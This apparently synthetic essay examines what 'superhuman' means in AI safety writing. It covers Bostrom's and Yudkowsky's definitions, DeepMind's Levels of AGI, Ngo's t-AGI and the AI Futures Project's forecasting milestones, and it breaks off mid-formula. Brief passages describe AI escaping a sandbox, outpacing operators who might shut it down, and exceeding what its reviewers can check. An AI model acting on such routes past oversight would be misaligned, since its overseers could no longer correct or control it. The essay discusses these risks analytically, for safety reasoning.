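# What "superhuman" means in AI safety, and what disagreement over the word costs

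## What people mean when they call an AI superhuman

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "superhuman" describes a system that performs better than people at some task or range of tasks. "Human-level" means about as able as a human. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, means AI that can do most or all cognitive tasks about as well as people. "Superintelligence", or ASI, means AI far better than people at virtually all of them. AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, relies heavily on these terms. Forecasters predict when such systems will arrive, and some public figures want governments to ban them. Yet two writers who use the same word often have different systems in mind. Some mean a stated level of ability, which a system has either reached or not. Others mean only "better than people" and leave readers to infer from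 context which people, and by how much.

### Human-level, AGI and superintelligence

The idea of superhuman AI predates the vocabulary now used for it. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The first definition that people still cite is by another British mathematician, I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. His definition requires the machine to far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, but he did not quantify "far",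 and he compared the machine with one person at a time, not with a team.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual word. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, although they can do things that no individual can. He also noted that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The paper's abstract uses "superhuman artificial intelligence" for the same idea, so Bostrom treated the two terms as interchangeable from early on.

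Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the definition that most later writers repeat: a mind is a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. The comparison is no longer with the best brains but with "humans". Another of Bostrom's formulations, which Wilks (2019) quoted in a critical lecture, again makes the comparison with "the best current human minds". Bostrom conceded that this formulation was vague.

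Definitions of AGI vary more widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets AGI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks and reserves ASI for systems that outperform large groups of experts. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, treats "full" AGI as a synonym for "super-human general-purpose AI", which performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. A system as good as a typical professional at everything would be past the AGI threshold under the first definition but well short of full AGI under the second.

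El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature causes confusion by often using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. Their own usage is inconsistent. They write that Bostrom substituted "superintelligence" for Good's "ultraintelligence", which would make the words synonyms, but a few lines later they define ultraintelligence as something beyond superintelligence, an AI that can also improve its own architecture. Good derived that ability from his definition of ultraintelligence, whereas El Louadi and Ben Romdhane make it part of the definition.

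"Human-level" and "superhuman" do not name successive stages of AI, at least if "human-level" means matching people at everything. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that an AI's skills may develop at different rates. By the time a machine has the last human skill, it will be far better than people at many of the others, as any such machine built in 2015 would have been at arithmetic. For this reason, AI Impacts (2014), the research project Grace was writing for, expects the first human-level system to be superhuman in practice.

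### Five questions the word leaves open

Calling an AI "superhuman" doesn't specify at which tasks it outperforms people, which people it outperforms, by how much, how reliably, or under what conditions of time, tools and cost. Chess is unusual because these details hardly matter there. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts with chess for that reason, then moves to cases where they matter more.

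**At which tasks?** Computers have long beaten people at narrow tasks from arithmetic to chess, which is why, as Wilks noted, Bostrom needed "many domains" in the definition. It can also be unclear what a single task includes. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that, without extra training, chess engines would play variants of the game badly, and flick chess worst of all. Modern AI systems are often called "jagged" because they are far above people at some tasks and below them at others, so superhuman performance at one task is only weak evidence of superhuman performance at similar ones.

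Whether an AI counts as superhuman depends on its comparison class, the people it is measured against. Typical adults, professionals, the best individual and an organised team are all in use. CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia, beat three of the four radiologists in its study. Since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, *Superhuman isn't well specified* estimates that the model was better than 99% of humans and about three-quarters of the specialists. It is unclear whether the model would be superhuman if exactly one gifted radiologist still beat it, or whether it would matter if that radiologist had retired or died.

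"Better than the best human" can mean a narrow lead or a very large one, and chess has machines of both kinds. The LessWrong post lists the best human at an Elo rating of 2837, the 1997 machine Deep Blue at about 2850 and the best engines at 3700. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts the score between two players. By the standard formula, Deep Blue would take about 52% of the points against that human, and a 3700-rated engine would take more than 99%. These figures are rough because engines and humans mostly play in separate pools.

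Some writers have tried to put the margin into numbers. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence, among other things, to beat teams of experts working under identical constraints. It takes the AI's average lead over the experts on a family of tasks and divides it by the standard error of that lead:

$$m = \frac{\text{AI's mean score} - \text{experts' mean score}}{\text{standard deviation of the task-by-task differences} / \sqrt{\text{number of tasks}}}$$

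The AI passes if *m* reaches a chosen cut-off, such as 2. *m* measures how sure the tester can be that the AI leads, not how large the lead is. Suppose the AI leads by one point on average and the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off of 2, the AI fails the test if it has 100 tasks, where *m* is 1, but passes if it has 400, where *m* is 2.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, uses differences between human researchers to measure how far an AI surpasses them. It defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over a "superhuman AI researcher" is twice the gap between the superhuman one and an automated version of the median researcher at a leading AI company. This definition specifies the size of the lead, but it requires a scale of research ability on which such gaps can be compared.

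Calling an AI superhuman also leaves open how reliably it beats humans, since an AI can do better on average and still sometimes fail badly. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), calls a machine only "weakly superhuman" if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. Opponents who look for weaknesses can turn an occasional failure into a regular one. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalled that odd tricks that would not work on a human reliably fool the best Go programs. Another LessWrong post, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, cites an AI for the video game StarCraft II that beat the leading player Serral in a best-of-five match but lost to a human who exploited its habits.

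Whether an AI counts as superhuman can depend on the test conditions. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of its day, scored 87.5% on the public version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles, while paid online workers averaged about 64%. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person could solve one for about $5. Restrictions can also favour the machine. *Superhuman isn't well specified* originally listed the video game Dota 2 among AI's superhuman performances, because an OpenAI system had beaten a top professional team. It dropped the example after a reader pointed out that the match had allowed only a small selection of the game's characters.

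Which conditions matter depends on the worry. AI Impacts separates AI that can match a human at any cost from AI that can do so at a human's price. An AI that seizes resources or causes destruction could be dangerous even if it were extremely expensive to run, but an employer deciding whether to replace staff cares about the price. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* set out another distinction, from Bostrom, between a mind that is merely faster than ours, a collective of many smaller intellects, and a mind that can do intellectual work people cannot do in practice. All three would be "better than people", but they would be good at different jobs.

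### A threshold or a comparison

"Superhuman" has two main readings in the literature. On the threshold reading, the word refers to a stated level, which a system has either reached or not. AI 2027, for example, defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI that matches the best human coder at the programming that AI research requires, works faster, and costs so little that its owner can run many copies at once. That definition specifies the tasks, the comparison class and, loosely, the conditions. It requires the AI to exceed humans in speed and affordability, but not to write better code than the best human.

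On the comparative reading, "superhuman" means "better than people", and context determines by how much, as it does with "tall". AI Impacts defines a superhuman system as one "meaningfully more capable than a human-level system", which leaves readers to judge what is meaningful. Many definitions of superintelligence mix the readings. AI 2027 defines it as a system "vastly better" than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires one "much better" than the best humans at virtually all such tasks. Both treat superintelligence as a milestone that forecasters can date, but neither specifies the size of the gap beyond "vastly" or "much".

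"Superhuman" is unclear partly because it is ambiguous, meaning that it has several senses, and partly because it is vague, meaning that it has no sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates the difference with "bat", which is ambiguous (an animal or a piece of sports equipment) but not obviously vague, and "bald", which is vague but not ambiguous. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by stating the intended meaning, but the word may still be vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the example of "tall". Even when we know that someone means tall for a member of a particular group, some members of that group are neither clearly tall nor clearly not. Likewise, a writer who specifies "better than professional radiologists" has given the comparison class but not the margin. A lead of half a point on one test is a borderline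 case, and further testing won't settle whether it is enough, because the word doesn't specify how large the lead must be.

When one author uses "superhuman" throughout a paper to mean better than the best individual, and another uses it to mean better than a team, a reader who moves between the papers is in much the same position as if the word had two meanings. Philosophers might object that the word isn't strictly ambiguous. "Aunt" has a single meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, and "superhuman" may likewise have a single meaning that doesn't specify who the AI is being compared with. That seems right as an account of the dictionary meaning.

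A writer can also stipulate a sharp cutoff, such as "at least 20 points above the median professional". The *Vagueness* entry treats this as taking a liberty with the word for a special purpose. Readers can judge the cutoff by how simple and useful it is and how close it is to existing usage, but nobody can show that it is the true one.

### An invented test

On a hypothetical test of professional skill, the median adult scores 50, the median professional 70, the best individual 90 and a well-organised team 95. An AI averages 80 but scores below 40 in one run out of ten.

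| What "superhuman" means | Is this AI superhuman? |
|---|---|
| Better on average than the median adult | Yes, by 30 points |
| Better on average than the median professional | Yes, by 10 points |
| Better on average than the median professional by at least 20 points | No |
| Better on average than the best individual | No, 10 points short |
| Better on average than a team | No, 15 points short |
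| Better than the median adult's score in every run | No |

Each row is a possible threshold, and adopting one settles whether the AI counts as superhuman. Someone who prefers the comparative reading can call the AI superhuman compared with ordinary adults, arguably superhuman compared with professionals, and not superhuman compared with the best individual. The comparison with professionals is arguable because the ordinary meaning of the word doesn't settle whether 10 points is enough. Two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether this AI is superhuman.

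If the bad runs average below 40, the other nine in ten must average more than 84, and no more than about 89 if scores cannot go below zero. So the AI does not overtake the best individual even when its bad runs are excluded. Running it twice and keeping the better answer would double the cost but cut bad results to one in a hundred, provided that the failures are independent and someone can tell which answer is better. A fair comparison would also need to account for how often a median professional has a day below 40, which the example leaves out.

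### Why safety arguments use the word

People use the word in safety arguments because many of these arguments begin at the point where people can no longer check an AI's work or outcompete it. Until then, they can find and correct a system's mistakes, or stop it by force. Yudkowsky argues that no person or group could predict the direction of a superintelligence's errors. Anyone with a good reason to think its estimate was 10% too low should assume that it had already allowed for that reason. Likewise, anyone who sees a better way for the AI to reach its goal should expect it not to take the worse one. Competition is central to Bostrom's case. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* includes the premise that such a system could bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. These two dangers call for different comparison classes. To escape checking, an AI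 only has to exceed what its reviewers can do in the time they have, but to win a conflict it might have to exceed governments and armies. Reviewers could therefore start missing an AI's errors long before it could defeat an organised opponent. Yudkowsky expects many, perhaps most, alignment problems to appear before full superintelligence, so he asks writers to name the particular ability that would cause each one.

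## The case for a fixed threshold

Yudkowsky's advice to name the ability behind each problem contains much of the case for a fixed threshold. If a danger depends on a specific ability, engineers can test for that ability and plan for the day a system has it. They cannot test or plan for "superhuman" AI until someone explains what would count. Forecasts need the same explanation. Someone who predicts superhuman AI by 2030 can almost certainly claim to have been right, because AI will by then be better than people at plenty of tasks, and a critic can dispute the claim as long as AI is still worse at a few.

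In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview with one of that scenario's authors, the host asks why superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Lifland first checks whether the host means AI better than the top human at every task, because the answer depends on which milestone "superhuman" refers to. When the writing began, Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had a median date of 2027 for AGI, meaning he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then. Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence may have been 2030, three years later.

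In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) likewise says that the criteria for AGI shift whenever machines master another task, and that this ambiguity "fuels unproductive debates". It proposes a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult in the range and quality of cognitive skills.

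### Yudkowsky's ladder

Yudkowsky's eight-level scale is the most detailed attempt to link degrees of ability to particular dangers. It ranks an AI within one domain, such as chess, by comparing it with the people who build or operate it.

| Rung | Meaning | Example | What follows for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing its operators cannot | Chess programs in 1966, against a master | None of its tactics should surprise them |
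| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986 | A tactic may surprise them, but the overall result should not |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | A home computer's chess in 1991, against a strong amateur | They can no longer count on winning a contest |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess programs just before 1996 | It will probably see the strategies that people see |
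| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 | They cannot foresee everything it might try |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs in about 2016 | It sees every opportunity that people see |
| Strongly superhuman | Better by orders of magnitude, or by methods people don't understand | Computer arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 | It may act before people can react, or win from a far worse position |
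| Optimal | Better play is impossible | Checkers programs in 2007 | No particular danger, but a known ceiling can rule out strongly superhuman play |

The ladder is useful because different safety plans fail at different rungs. If a company keeps an AI on a computer that only a skilled hacker could break out of, that plan may no longer be safe once the AI is par-human at hacking, well before anyone would call it superhuman. If staff try to think of every harmful strategy in advance and block each one, their plan fails at the superhuman rung. Shutting the system down after it misbehaves might work until the AI can act faster than the staff can respond. Yudkowsky could not have made these distinctions with "human-level", a term he advises against, or with "superhuman" alone.

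"Efficient" is the least familiar level. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online wiki, calls an agent efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Epistemic efficiency means you can't tell in which direction its estimates are wrong. Instrumental efficiency means you can't find a better strategy for its goals. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have both. The stock market comes close to epistemic efficiency. Its prices are often wrong, but anyone who claims to predict 10% monthly moves in the main American share index is almost certainly mistaken. Instrumental efficiency is rarer. An ordinary chess player should treat a modern engine as instrumentally efficient, since any move that looks like a blunder probably isn't one. According to the entry, a grandmaster with hours to think need not defer to the engine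 as much.

A system can be strongly superhuman without being efficient. It is strongly superhuman if it performs far better than people, and efficient only if people can't find anything to correct. Imagine a Go program that decisively beats the world champion in game after game, with moves that no human understands, but always misplays one rare formation that a good amateur would handle easily. The program is strongly superhuman but not efficient, because an amateur could improve its results by taking over whenever the formation appeared. Its designers should expect to lose to it at Go, but they can't assume that it will notice everything they would.

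The rungs also don't always come in the order of the table. People can learn to play perfect tic-tac-toe with a little practice. A program that plays perfectly is optimal, and human advice cannot help it, but it isn't superhuman, because a competent child will draw every game against it.

Even with definitions this careful, people can disagree about where a system stands. The ladder puts chess programs at about the efficient rung in 2016 because human-machine teams were starting to lose to machines playing alone. Arbital's entry is stricter, and holds that chess programs had not reached the point where every apparent mistake must actually be a good move. Both observations could be true, because a team can lose when its human interferes too often, even if the human could still have improved a few moves.

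A bigger inconsistency is with a companion entry, *Superintelligent*, in which Yudkowsky splits the superhuman range into "weakly" and "strongly" superhuman. Neither category matches the ladder. A weakly superhuman machine can occasionally lose to the best humans, whereas a superhuman machine on the ladder always wins. A strongly superhuman machine needs only "a significant margin" over all humans, but on the ladder it must be orders of magnitude better or play in ways that people fail to understand. A chess program that comfortably beat every grandmaster with moves they could follow would be strongly superhuman in the companion entry but only superhuman on the ladder. The difference matters beyond chess because the companion entry defines superintelligence as being strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain.

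In the discussion below Arbital's entry, a commenter objected that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. Most concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and the commenter saw no qualitative change in the safety problem when a system becomes smarter in every way. Almost none of the dangers require efficiency, though it would be sufficient for many of them. The argument had started with the entry's claim that corporations are not superintelligences, because outsiders can often see their mistakes. For example, a company's share price may jump when it sacks its chief executive. The commenter thought this disagreement was about the meaning of "superhuman", and that refusing to compare corporations to superintelligences wasted a chance to explain the alignment problem. A reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs,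 but defended the concept as a short answer to anyone who expects a very capable AI to overlook a plan that a human can see.

The objection seems right about efficiency, and it counts against treating any single rung as the point where danger begins. It is a weaker objection to the ladder itself, since a writer can pick the lowest rung that an argument needs. But the ladder can't supply one level for all purposes, because its rungs are fixed relations between an AI and its operators. The same program may be superhuman relative to one company's staff and only par-human relative to another's.

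### Percentiles and time limits

Another way to fix the level is to rank the AI among people. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, classifies systems by performance and generality. The performance levels, as summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), start at Level 1, "Emerging", which is roughly equal to an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. Level 5, "Superhuman", means better than every human. A system can reach a high level on one narrow task without being general, and Morris et al. classed the chatbots of the time as only Emerging AGI.

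A system's level can depend on the restriction to "skilled adults". CheXNet, the pneumonia detector, would be a Virtuoso at its task if ranked against everyone, but only Competent if ranked against radiologists. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) omits this restriction when it summarizes the scheme, and describes the levels by the share of "people" a system outperforms. It also gives the top level as "more than 100%", which no system could achieve.

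The retellings differ even on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* rates it superhuman at Go, whereas *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme with AlphaGo and Deep Blue one level lower, as Virtuosos. Few AI systems have a clearer record against people than AlphaGo and Deep Blue. If careful readers can disagree about whether AlphaGo is superhuman, percentiles alone will not settle the harder cases.

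The top level also leaves open whether "every human" includes humans working together. A system could outperform each of a thousand specialists individually but not a laboratory that employed them all. *From AGI to ASI* equates its median-human AGI with Competent AGI and calls its ASI similar to the top level, but it requires ASI to outperform large groups of experts.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo compares a system with a group of experts, each working under a time limit. A *t*-AGI outperforms most of them at most kinds of cognitive work when the limit is *t*. A one-second AGI must recognise objects and answer quick trivia questions. A one-minute AGI must answer questions about a short text or video, and a one-hour AGI must handle most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or sitting an exam. A one-month AGI must also write large pieces of software and make new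 scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI could do nearly everything, since people can usually break longer projects into parts.

Ngo adds group size to the definition to extend it beyond a single expert. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity working together for a year. That is a far higher threshold than Level 5 of *Levels of AGI*, at least if Level 5 compares the AI with one person at a time.

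Ngo offered this as a continuous spectrum to replace a yes-or-no threshold, but it still serves the threshold view well, because anyone who picks a value of *t* has a stated level to test. Ngo used it to make predictions for the end of 2025, including that AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes, and that the best humans would still be better at carrying out a plan robustly over several days. A tester could check the first prediction by giving people and machines the same ten-minute tasks. The top of the scale can't be tested this way, because nobody can organise eight billion people into a control group for a year.

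Percentiles and time limits both require a set of tasks and good measurements of how people perform on them, which are themselves hard to get. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, argues that a lack of empirical grounding still makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to design good rules.

### Milestones for forecasters

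The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has taken the threshold view furthest. It forecasts named milestones and has largely abandoned "AGI" as a technical term, though it still uses the word loosely. Two of the milestones concern coding, and another depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Stated test |
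|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | On 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best engineer |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace the company's entire coding staff | On 5% of the computing budget, AI alone codes as productively as today's human coders would without AI |
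| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Automate AI research completely | Also an AC, with research taste as good as if every human researcher matched the best one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice their own lead over the median professional | It could do those jobs at that level |

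*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets the threshold for a superhuman coder at the equivalent of 30 copies of a company's best engineer for every engineer it has, each working at 30 times normal speed. A company with 100 research engineers would gain the equivalent of 3,000 copies, which could in principle do the work of 90,000 engineers. An Automated Coder only has to match the company's existing engineers.

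The tests don't always match the definitions. An AI could do 95% of remote jobs as well as the people who now hold them without matching the top experts in those fields, so it might pass the stated test for TED-AI but not meet the definition. The term "Superhuman AI Researcher" may also mislead readers, because the AI's research taste only has to match that of the best human.

The ASI rule is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that a profession has a rating scale on which the median professional scores 2400 and the best human 2850. The best human leads by 450 points. Twice that is 900, so an ASI must score at least

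$$2850 + 2 \times (2850 - 2400) = 3750$$

If this were a chess scale, even the best engines, at about 3700, would narrowly miss.

The AI Futures Project words the rule as a gap "2x greater" than the human one. Most readers will take that to mean twice as large, but it could also mean larger by twice the original, or three times as large. That would make the gap 1,350 points and raise the threshold to 4200. A formula in a footnote confirms the first reading, which puts the threshold at 3750.

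That footnote also gives a method for comparing gaps when no rating scale exists. It estimates where the AI would rank in an imaginary, unlimited population of similar people, as if sampled from parallel Earths, and converts the rank into standard deviations above the median. The result therefore depends on the size of the profession. If the 2850-rated human is the best of 1,000 people whose ratings follow a bell curve, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the ASI must be about 9.3 above it. Only about one person in 100 billion billion would score that high. If the same profession grew to a million people, its best member would probably be about 4.8 standard deviations above the median, with a rating near 3090, and the ASI threshold would rise from 3750 to nearly 4480. The AI Futures Project anticipated this problem, so it compares the AI with a hypothetical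 workforce in which everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, has trained for the job.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone from superhuman coder to Automated Coder. The new milestone drops the requirements for 30 times as many agents and 30 times the speed, and it compares AI with the staff as a whole instead of the best engineer. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's headline dates from before and after the change therefore refer to different events.

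The two milestones differ enormously in raw output but may be close in time. In one of their two models, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AI would take about four months to become fast and cheap enough once it had the skill, though their 80% range ran from two weeks to two and a half years. The December 2025 model, using Lifland's estimates for both milestones, put the Automated Coder in late 2030 and the superhuman coder about a year later. The AI Futures Project now describes the superhuman coder, the older milestone, as "similar but somewhat stronger".

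| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Median of 2028 for Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland |
| December 2025 | AC | Median of late 2029 for Kokotajlo, mid-2032 for Lifland |
| April 2026 | AC | Median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo; Lifland's moved forward by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

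Between April and December 2025, Kokotajlo's headline date slipped by one to two years. The new milestone was easier, so the slip on a fixed milestone was larger. The group also ran both its old and new models on the old milestone. With Lifland's central estimates, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how the growth trend behaves, and the new model put it in December 2031. Readers needed that calculation to tell how much of the shift came from the change of milestone.

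Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published the latest figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The figures changed mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They also tie a policy recommendation to a milestone, arguing that the industry should urgently pause or slow down if a SAR is coming in 2027, because companies are not on track to align one.

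Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees about the date and puts a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Because both sides name the milestone, readers can see that they disagree modestly about timing, not about what "superhuman" means. Mowshowitz says careful people will be precise when they discuss these dates, and notes that forecasters can be counting down to quite different things, including a capability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which humans can no longer change course, and everyone's death.

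Separate forecasts for precisely defined milestones can also help forecasters notice details of their own views that a single date for "superhuman AI" would hide. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* initially placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, they found they were close to Lifland on both Automated Coder and TED-AI, but expected the first a little sooner and the second a little later.

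### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The obvious objection is that these numbers only look scientific. Nothing special happens at 30 copies, at the 99th percentile or at twice the human gap, and nobody can yet measure research taste in standard deviations. Lifland admits in the AXRP interview that vague statements are more likely to be true and that any one detailed scenario is unlikely.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Lifland and Jurkovic themselves. They shared a definition of "superhuman coder" that had a number for every important condition. To predict when such a coder would arrive, they had to estimate the time horizon it would need on METR's test. Time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland's central estimate of the required time horizon was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200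 years. Jurkovic's was six weeks. They agreed on the definition but differed by a factor of about 80 over which test result would show that an AI had met it.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to regard this as a serious weakness. It was unclear what time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one did. The group now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that the wait for an Automated Coder is

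$$\text{months to AC} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

where *D* is the doubling time in months, *U*<sub>now</sub> is today's uplift and *U*<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift at which AI could replace the coding staff. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a doubling time of five months, a current uplift of 2 and a threshold of 20. That gives 21 months, or about May 2028. Evidence since then has made that date look late, but the formula is still a good way to test how much the arbitrary choice of threshold matters.

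The exact threshold has little effect on the forecast date in this model. Halving it to an uplift of 10 brings the date forward by only about five months, and raising it to 32, the figure in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four. Uncertainty about the current uplift has a much larger effect. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, while an internal Anthropic survey in April gave an average of 4. With the threshold held at 20, the wait is about 44 months using the first figure and 13 using the second. So in this model, a better estimate of how much AI speeds up engineers today would improve forecasts more than a more exact threshold would. This wouldn't hold if progress were slow or stalled, because a small change in the threshold could then move the date by years.

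A threshold can also be checked even if it is arbitrary, just as an examiner can tell who passed an exam without proving that 60% was the only reasonable pass mark. Such checks have already exposed forecasting errors. Less than three months before METR's estimate, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues reported the miss and listed possible reasons. A forecast that AI would soon speed up research, with no number attached, would have looked like a success.

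Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider group of forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Both exercises mostly scored numerical predictions about intermediate progress. They could not score forecasts of TED-AI or ASI, which had not yet arrived, so they are better evidence for making precise predictions than for any particular definition of superhuman.

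Publishing numbers also invites correction. A LessWrong user called Titotal criticized the model behind the 2025 forecasts in detail. Mowshowitz remarked in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that posting a wrong answer at length is how one gets criticism that good.

A precise measure can still miss what its author cared about. AI 2027 predicted how prominent AI would be in the public mind and tracked it with a particular survey question. The survey showed no progress, which made this the scenario's biggest error by its authors' own count. Yet they believe AI has become much more prominent, and they now wonder whether they chose the wrong question. Keeping the measure at least exposed the problem, because they would probably have marked the prediction correct if they had judged it by general impression.

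The definition of a fixed threshold also has to stay the same over time. In AI 2027, "superhuman AI researcher" meant the equivalent of a company's best researchers, 30 times as many and 30 times as fast. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project kept the name but lowered the requirement to matching the best researchers, without the extra copies or speed, and explained the change in a footnote. A reader who remembers the original definition will therefore think the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 means considerably more than it does.

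## The case for a loose comparison

The redefinition of "superhuman AI researcher" matters because a forecast depends on it. Many other arguments about advanced AI treat ability as a continuum and require only a large gap between AI and people, so defining exactly where "superhuman" begins would add nothing to them.

*From AGI to ASI*, by fourteen Google DeepMind researchers, defends this view. The researchers discuss what might slow progress from AGI to ASI and four possible routes: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that speeds up AI research. They say intuitive descriptions of AGI and ASI are enough for this purpose, provided that the two are far apart. They concede that a system at expert level in a broad range of fields, but no higher, would arguably be superintelligent too. They leave it somewhere between AGI and ASI because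 their analysis doesn't need a finer classification.

Some of their arguments clearly hold without a precise threshold for "superhuman". Developers can copy an AI together with its memories, run the copies in parallel and pool what they learn, none of which people can do. These advantages grow with computing power, so the gap between AI and people widens as hardware improves, whether the original AI matched a typical professional or the best one. Their argument about price is that if the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $15,000 in eight years and less than $1,000 in ten. Someone could doubt that costs will keep falling so fast, but the calculation is the same whatever "superhuman" means.

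Thresholds can be useful even on a continuous scale. Body temperature varies continuously, but doctors find it useful to call 38°C a fever because they have to decide whom to treat. The DeepMind researchers have no comparable decision to make. Their case for coarse descriptions is strong because of what they want to find out, but it would be much weaker for someone who had to act when an AI reached a certain level.

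### The Legg-Hutter score

The researchers rely on a formula that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to show that a continuum of intelligence is coherent. Legg and Hutter first define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and it pursues a goal by collecting rewards from its environment. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coins and rules are the environment, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, but a clever player who noticed that the coins were heavily biased would change the guess.

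The formula adds up the agent's performance over every such environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- *π* is the agent, and *Υ*(*π*) is its score.
- *μ* is a single environment. *E* is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
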